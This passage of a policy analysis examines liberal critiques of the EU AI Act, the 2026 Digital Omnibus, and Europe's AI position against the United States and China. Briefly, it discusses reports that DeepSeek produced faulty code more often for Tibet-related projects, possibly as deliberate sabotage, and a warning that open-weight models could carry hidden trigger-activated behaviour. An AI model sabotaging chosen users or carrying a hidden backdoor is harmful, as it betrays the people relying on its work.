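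The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of problems companies have, but not of how common or expensive those problems are. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, gave the researchers access to its network, so participants may have been more worried about the Act than the average business. Most also had no experience of working under the high-risk rules, which had not yet taken effect, so they could describe the cost of preparing but not whether the rules prevented harm or brought in customers.

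The FDP paper cites a 2022 survey by the industry association Bitkom, in which only 5 percent of companies with fewer than 100 employees used AI. The Act was not yet law, so its duties cannot have caused this low use. Fear of future rules may have contributed, as may a lack of money, skills or useful products.

### The case for clear rules

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* treats good regulation as the foundation of innovation and presents the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma. Lawmakers can easily change the course of a new technology before they know its effects, but by the time they know them, the technology is often too established to change. According to the paper, the Act intervenes early enough to prevent harm while staying flexible enough for innovation.

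Liberals also worry about what lawmakers cannot foresee, but conclude that lawmakers should wait or run trials. The two views are closest in the FDP's demand for a law that can be revised in light of experience, but the party's paper asked only for a power to downgrade high-risk uses. The Act also lets the Commission add new ones, which is necessary if the law is to be revised in response to harm as well as unnecessary caution.

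*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argued in October 2026 that innovation depends on trust and that pro-innovation regulation builds it. Regulation could build trust in recruitment software, for example. Employers cannot see whether the software ranks applicants fairly, so a careful developer struggles to charge more than a careless one. If only products that met certain standards could carry a mark, employers could recognise them and careful developers could charge more.

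The mark's value depends on enforcement, especially because most developers of high-risk systems can award it to themselves. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, think the Act could become a global benchmark, but only if it is enforced effectively and can adapt. Fabio Ashtar Telarico, writing on Bulgaria in the European Liberal Forum's 2024 volume, fears that smaller and poorer countries will struggle to supervise AI and that large technology companies could capture their regulators. Uuk also reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement. Liberals who want self-assessment therefore also have a reason to want well-funded authorities.

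Rights groups and businesses judge the Act differently. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act* (2025) calls the law an important initiative to protect fundamental rights but says it has major flaws. Its examples include car insurers that charge people with almost identical profiles different prices, and authorities or companies that monitor public spaces and classify people as dangerous. AlgorithmWatch shares the FDP's concern about surveillance but extends it to private companies.

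### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU changed the Act before most of it applied. The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. In the recitals, lawmakers blame late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities for making compliance more burdensome than expected. They say they want to keep the same level of protection.

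National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models still apply, and that most transparency duties started on schedule in August.

Some of the relief is permanent. Small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, can use a simplified form for technical documentation. Employers and developers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to support their learning. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a feature that only adds convenience does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger people or property. Machinery now falls mainly under its own safety law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements.

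The Omnibus also adds restrictions. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. For general image generators, the ban applies only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. This is close to what liberals ask for, because it targets a particular harm and leaves the underlying technology legal. The EU's AI Office also gained powers to inspect companies, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of their average daily turnover.

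The table compares the FDP's demands of January 2023 with the original Act and the Omnibus.

| FDP demand | AI Act of 2024 | Digital Omnibus of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower definition of AI | Definition close to the OECD's | No change |
| A power to downgrade harmless uses | Yes | New power to limit duties that product laws already cover |
| Self-assessment for most high-risk systems | Yes, including for hiring | No change for hiring |
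| Practical guides for start-ups | Some guidance | Simplified form and more guidelines |
| Sandboxes suited to small firms | At least one per country by August 2026 | Later deadline, August 2027, and an optional EU sandbox |
| Clearer duties along the supply chain | Partly | More detailed duties to share information, with fines |
| No biometric recognition in public | Ban with exceptions | No change |

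The FDP had already won several of its demands in 2024, so its later description of the Act as a threat to the industry looks one-sided. The Omnibus gave small firms further help but did nothing about facial recognition. The biggest change for the firm that ranks applicants is the delay, because its paperwork is simpler but it still has almost all the duties in the original Act.

The extra time is useful only if the standards and guidance arrive. Under the recitals, the Commission should have them ready "in due time", but the new start dates no longer depend on whether it does. If they are late again, the firm will have the same problem in December 2027 that it would have had in August 2026. A larger competitor could pay lawyers to interpret the law without the standards and guidance.

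## Europe's position against the United States and China

Many liberals who want lighter AI rules fear that Europe is falling behind. The foundation has published more on this than on the pause letter or the AI Act. In July 2026 its Taipei office released *The Geopolitics of AI App Exports* by Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations. The paper compares downloads of American, Chinese and European chatbots worldwide.

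### The download figures

Weber counted downloads of selected AI chat apps on Android devices, from each app's launch to the end of April 2026. Céline Nauer and Frederic Spohr, who work for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation in Taiwan, summarise his results in the foundation's *America Leads, China Is Catching Up, Europe Is Falling Behind*. The last column below is calculated from their totals.

| Origin | Main apps | Downloads | Share |
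|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | 1.35 billion | 86.7% |
| China | Dola, DeepSeek, Qwen | 205 million | 13.2% |
| France | Mistral's Vibe, formerly Le Chat | 1.26 million | 0.08% |

Almost 87 percent of Vibe's downloads came from the EU, and fewer than 200,000 came from the rest of the world. Even in France, people are more likely to download Grok than Vibe.

Chinese apps do best in Southeast Asia and Latin America. They account for 47 percent of the downloads examined in the Philippines, 38 percent in Indonesia and Peru, 30 percent in Mexico, 28 percent in Malaysia and 27 percent in Argentina. They also lead in Russia and Belarus, where ChatGPT and other American services are unavailable or restricted.

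Most of this growth comes from Dola, a chatbot made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It has 144 million downloads, about 70 percent of the Chinese total, while DeepSeek has 58 million. Nauer and Spohr attribute Dola's rise largely to social media advertising, especially on TikTok. In Mexico alone, ByteDance ran more than 400 different ads in October 2025. A European start-up with an equally good chatbot would have to buy ads on other companies' platforms, regardless of what the AI Act required.

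Downloads are a rough measure of success. Someone who installs Dola after seeing an ad and deletes it the next day counts as much as someone who uses ChatGPT every morning. The figures also leave out iPhones, web browsers and business software, which matters for Mistral because it also sells to companies. According to *Europas KI-Problem* (2026), one in ten German companies uses a European model, far more than Vibe's share of app downloads.

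The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's press release, *China Expands Its Global AI Power*, calls Chinese apps' 47 percent in the Philippines a "market share". The article more accurately describes the figure as a share of the downloads examined, though it too uses "market shares" for Mexico. If most Filipinos use ChatGPT in a browser, Chinese apps could have nearly half the downloads but a much smaller part of the market.

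### Technological spheres of influence

Weber has used the term "technological spheres of influence" since 2020 for geographic areas where an outside power has a privileged ability to control technology. In his example, nobody abroad could tamper with the punched cards that once controlled a German loom, but a hacker can sabotage a loom connected to the internet. Weber thinks AI makes this control "intelligent" because a system can work out for itself how to serve the company or country behind it.

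One of Weber's examples comes from the security firm CrowdStrike. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's article reports indications that DeepSeek more often produced faulty code for projects connected with Tibet, but Weber's abstract states this as fact. His explanation is that the Chinese Communist Party tells companies to follow its values, and DeepSeek's model then determines where to apply them.

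The faulty code does not prove deliberate sabotage, because training a model to avoid political topics could also make it worse at any task that mentions them. The customer gets bad code in either case, but only deliberate sabotage would show that Beijing can choose which customers to harm.

The second example is clearer because a government acted openly. The United States temporarily imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so the measure led to a broader shutdown. Companies and researchers who had built their work around the models suddenly lost access.

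A European company therefore faces two dangers, and protection against one may not help with the other. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so Beijing cannot switch off a Chinese model obtained this way. cep's *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models* accepts The Economist's point that this offers insurance against an American lockout. But the think tank warns that such a model could contain hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger, for example in a crisis over Taiwan.

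### The foundation's advice to Europe

Nauer and Spohr recommend partnering with "AI middle powers" such as South Korea and Canada, being cautious about Chinese open models, and investing in embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical devices). They do not recommend deregulation.

Their model is the partnership that Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced in April 2026. They want a network of reliable partners so that no single provider can leave Europe without access. In *Marginalizing Europe*, Weber and Laha (2026) also propose tying Southeast Asian markets into Europe's supply chain, because Chinese manufacturers route exports through the region. Partnerships would spread the risk of losing access, but they can replace the best American models only if the partners build something comparable.

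The advice on robots builds on an existing European strength. Nauer and Spohr think Europe "missed the chatbot era" but is better placed for robotics, provided it also builds the apps that control the machines. In *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni warns that Europe's lead in advanced robotics is at risk. Regulation may matter more for robots than it did for chatbots, since a robot can injure someone and its maker has to comply with product safety law.

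Caution about Chinese models is the most urgent of the three recommendations, because developers in Europe already use them heavily. In October 2026 the foundation published a follow-up study by Weber and Nauer, *China's AI Sweeps Into Europe*. Krempl (2026) reports its main finding in *Forscher*: Chinese models processed 61 percent of the German tokens on OpenRouter in July and August. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, and tokens are the small units of text that models read and write. A year earlier, the Chinese models' share in Europe was about 15 percent. The study attributes the rise to low prices, good performance and permissive licences.

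A survey of companies seems to show the opposite. Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) found that German companies hardly use Chinese AI and that American providers are extending their lead. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *KI-Modelle aus China?* (2026), 2 percent of companies use DeepSeek and 1 percent use Alibaba's Qwen.

Both results can be right, because Bitkom counted companies and the foundation's study counted tokens. Suppose 98 companies each send 1 million tokens a month to American models, and two software firms each send 80 million to Chinese ones. Only 2 percent of the companies use Chinese AI, but Chinese models process 62 percent of the tokens. OpenRouter's data also leave out companies that buy directly from an AI provider.

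Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), on the Chinese state-run site china.org.cn, reports that in November Chinese models led OpenRouter's worldwide token count for the 30th week in a row. But in software implementation, the task on which customers spend most, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of spending, compared with 10.1 percent for the leading Chinese model.

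Some companies may also use Chinese AI without knowing it, because it is built into software they bought. The follow-up study suggests that politicians consider requiring software providers to disclose which language models they use. The foundation's work on competition therefore includes a proposal for a new rule.

### How much does regulation explain?

Tim Meyer's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), a paper for the market-liberal Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, calls the AI Act too rigid and warns that companies may move their work to other countries, an argument that Nauer and Spohr leave out. In his 2024 report to the EU, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi also blamed inconsistent and restrictive rules for much of Europe's weak competitiveness.

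There is some evidence that regulation delays AI launches in Europe. According to Zach Meyers, technology firms have occasionally delayed AI features there at least partly because of the AI Act. Euronews' *Studie* (2026) reports a study that found that data protection rules slow the launch of large models in Europe. As liberals say, these delays disadvantage European users. But they do not explain why Europe has so few AI producers, since a late American launch gives a European competitor more time without its main rival.

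Csernatoni thinks Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, also deters founders and investors, so start-ups choose safer projects or leave. This could matter a lot, but it is hard to measure because nobody can count the companies that people decided not to found.

The timing makes it hard to blame the AI Act for Europe's lag. Europe was already far behind when the Act took effect, and most of the high-risk duties still do not apply. The EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, could explain more of the gap. But Meyers points out that Europe had already missed the productivity boom that computers brought to American services in the 1990s.

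Private investment explains more of the gap. According to figures Meyer cites, AI companies received $471 billion in private investment in the United States between 2013 and 2024, $119 billion in China and $13 billion in Germany. The American figure is 36 times the German one, although the American economy is only about six times as large. The United States also produced 6,956 new AI companies in that period, and Germany produced 394. Dividing investment by new companies gives about $68 million per company in the United States and $33 million in Germany.

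Regulation and a lack of capital overlap as explanations, because investors pay less for a company if they expect rules to reduce its profits. Financial rules can also keep money away from start-ups. Meyer wants to loosen the restrictions on institutional investors and integrate Europe's capital markets, which would deregulate finance rather than AI.

Europe also lacks computing power. The foundation's online essay *Artificial Intelligence is Not a Race* calls AI a struggle over computing power, responsibility and democratic sovereignty. Europe's data centres had a third of the capacity of American ones in 2024, according to iwd's *Die KI-Baustellen der EU* (2026). Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera calculate in *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025) that a possible German "gigafactory", the largest computing centre then planned in the country, would be at least 50 times smaller than the largest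 clusters announced elsewhere.

Germany has good research but produces few notable AI models. The expert commission that advises the federal government on innovation counted nine from Germany between 2023 and 2025 and 250 from the United States, The Decoder reports. The commission blames Germany's difficulty in turning ideas into products. The Decoder's headline also mentions regulations that favour American competitors, which supports the liberal argument that rules can help the largest firms.

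Energy affects how quickly Europe can build data centres. A centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so every extra cent per kilowatt-hour costs its owner almost €9 million a year. Connecting to the grid may be harder than paying for the electricity. IW's *NRW als KI-Standort* (2026) identifies grid connections as a possible short-term bottleneck in Germany and recommends faster permits.

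The fragmentation of the European market is another cause, but cutting EU law could make it worse. A start-up in Texas can sell across the United States in one language, while a German one selling across the EU has to deal with different languages, authorities and interpretations of the same law. Meyers says data protection law failed to create a uniform market because authorities interpreted it differently, and he fears the same will happen with the AI Act. He wants the EU's AI Office to be more assertive in keeping national authorities consistent.

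A comparison within the EU also counts against regulation as the main explanation. WIK's *Artificial intelligence across the European Union* finds that northern Europe and the Benelux countries lead in AI, while Germany is only slightly above the EU average. These countries share the same EU rules, so the study looks for the cause in differences in education, labour markets and digital infrastructure. Those differences are a better explanation for Germany's lag behind Denmark than for Europe's lag behind the United States, since a shared rule could slow every member state equally.

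Csernatoni concludes that scarce venture capital, a fragmented market and dependence on foreign cloud companies hinder Europe far more than regulation does. The evidence mostly supports her about laws written specifically for AI. She is less convincing when she attributes American and Chinese dominance to state-backed investment rather than looser rules. Her main current American example is Stargate, a $500 billion private project that the government helps with easier land-use permits and access to cheap energy and water. Easier permits are a form of deregulation, so liberals have a better case against the rules that slow data centres and investment than against the AI Act.

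### Public money and security rules

Nauer and Spohr say Europe "must invest" in embodied AI, but don't say whether governments or private investors should pay. Meyer rejects new subsidies. Csernatoni wants public money to attract private capital, and cites an estimate from the Bertelsmann Stiftung that full digital independence would cost €300 billion over ten years. Per year, that is more than four times the $8 billion in AI venture capital that the EU attracted in 2023.

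Liberals can justify some public spending. A company that picks a cheap foreign model keeps the savings, but other people share the damage if a foreign government later manipulates the model or cuts off access. This is a reason for governments to pay for infrastructure that many firms can use, such as computing centres and grid connections. The case for subsidising one national champion is weaker, because officials would have to guess which company will succeed.

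The European Commission's Tech Sovereignty package is meant to speed up the construction of computing and cloud capacity (Obinger, *Europa hinkt beim Ausbau von KI-Infrastruktur hinterher*, 2026). Germany's expert commission, EFI, also calls for more computing infrastructure in its *Jahresgutachten 2026* (2026), along with excellent research and innovation-friendly rules. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation presents a new study on its Taipei office's page which finds that Germany still has much to do on AI infrastructure.

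Security rules are a harder test for liberals. Nauer and Spohr urge caution about Chinese models because ways to misuse them are "only gradually becoming visible". This is a precautionary argument, and following it could mean giving up the best open-weight models. According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, the top seven are all Chinese.

In tests described in MPF's *Guided Intelligence*, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Communist Party's guidance of public opinion. The paper warns that under the AI Act, Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing where its model came from.

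The disclosure duty would be a milder response to this than a ban. The small firm that ranks job applicants might build its product on Qwen to save money. A ban would make it pay for another model even if Qwen ranked applicants fairly. With disclosure, an employer could ask for extra tests or choose another supplier. The duty should cover American models too, because an employer whose software depends on Claude needs a backup in case Washington restricts access again.
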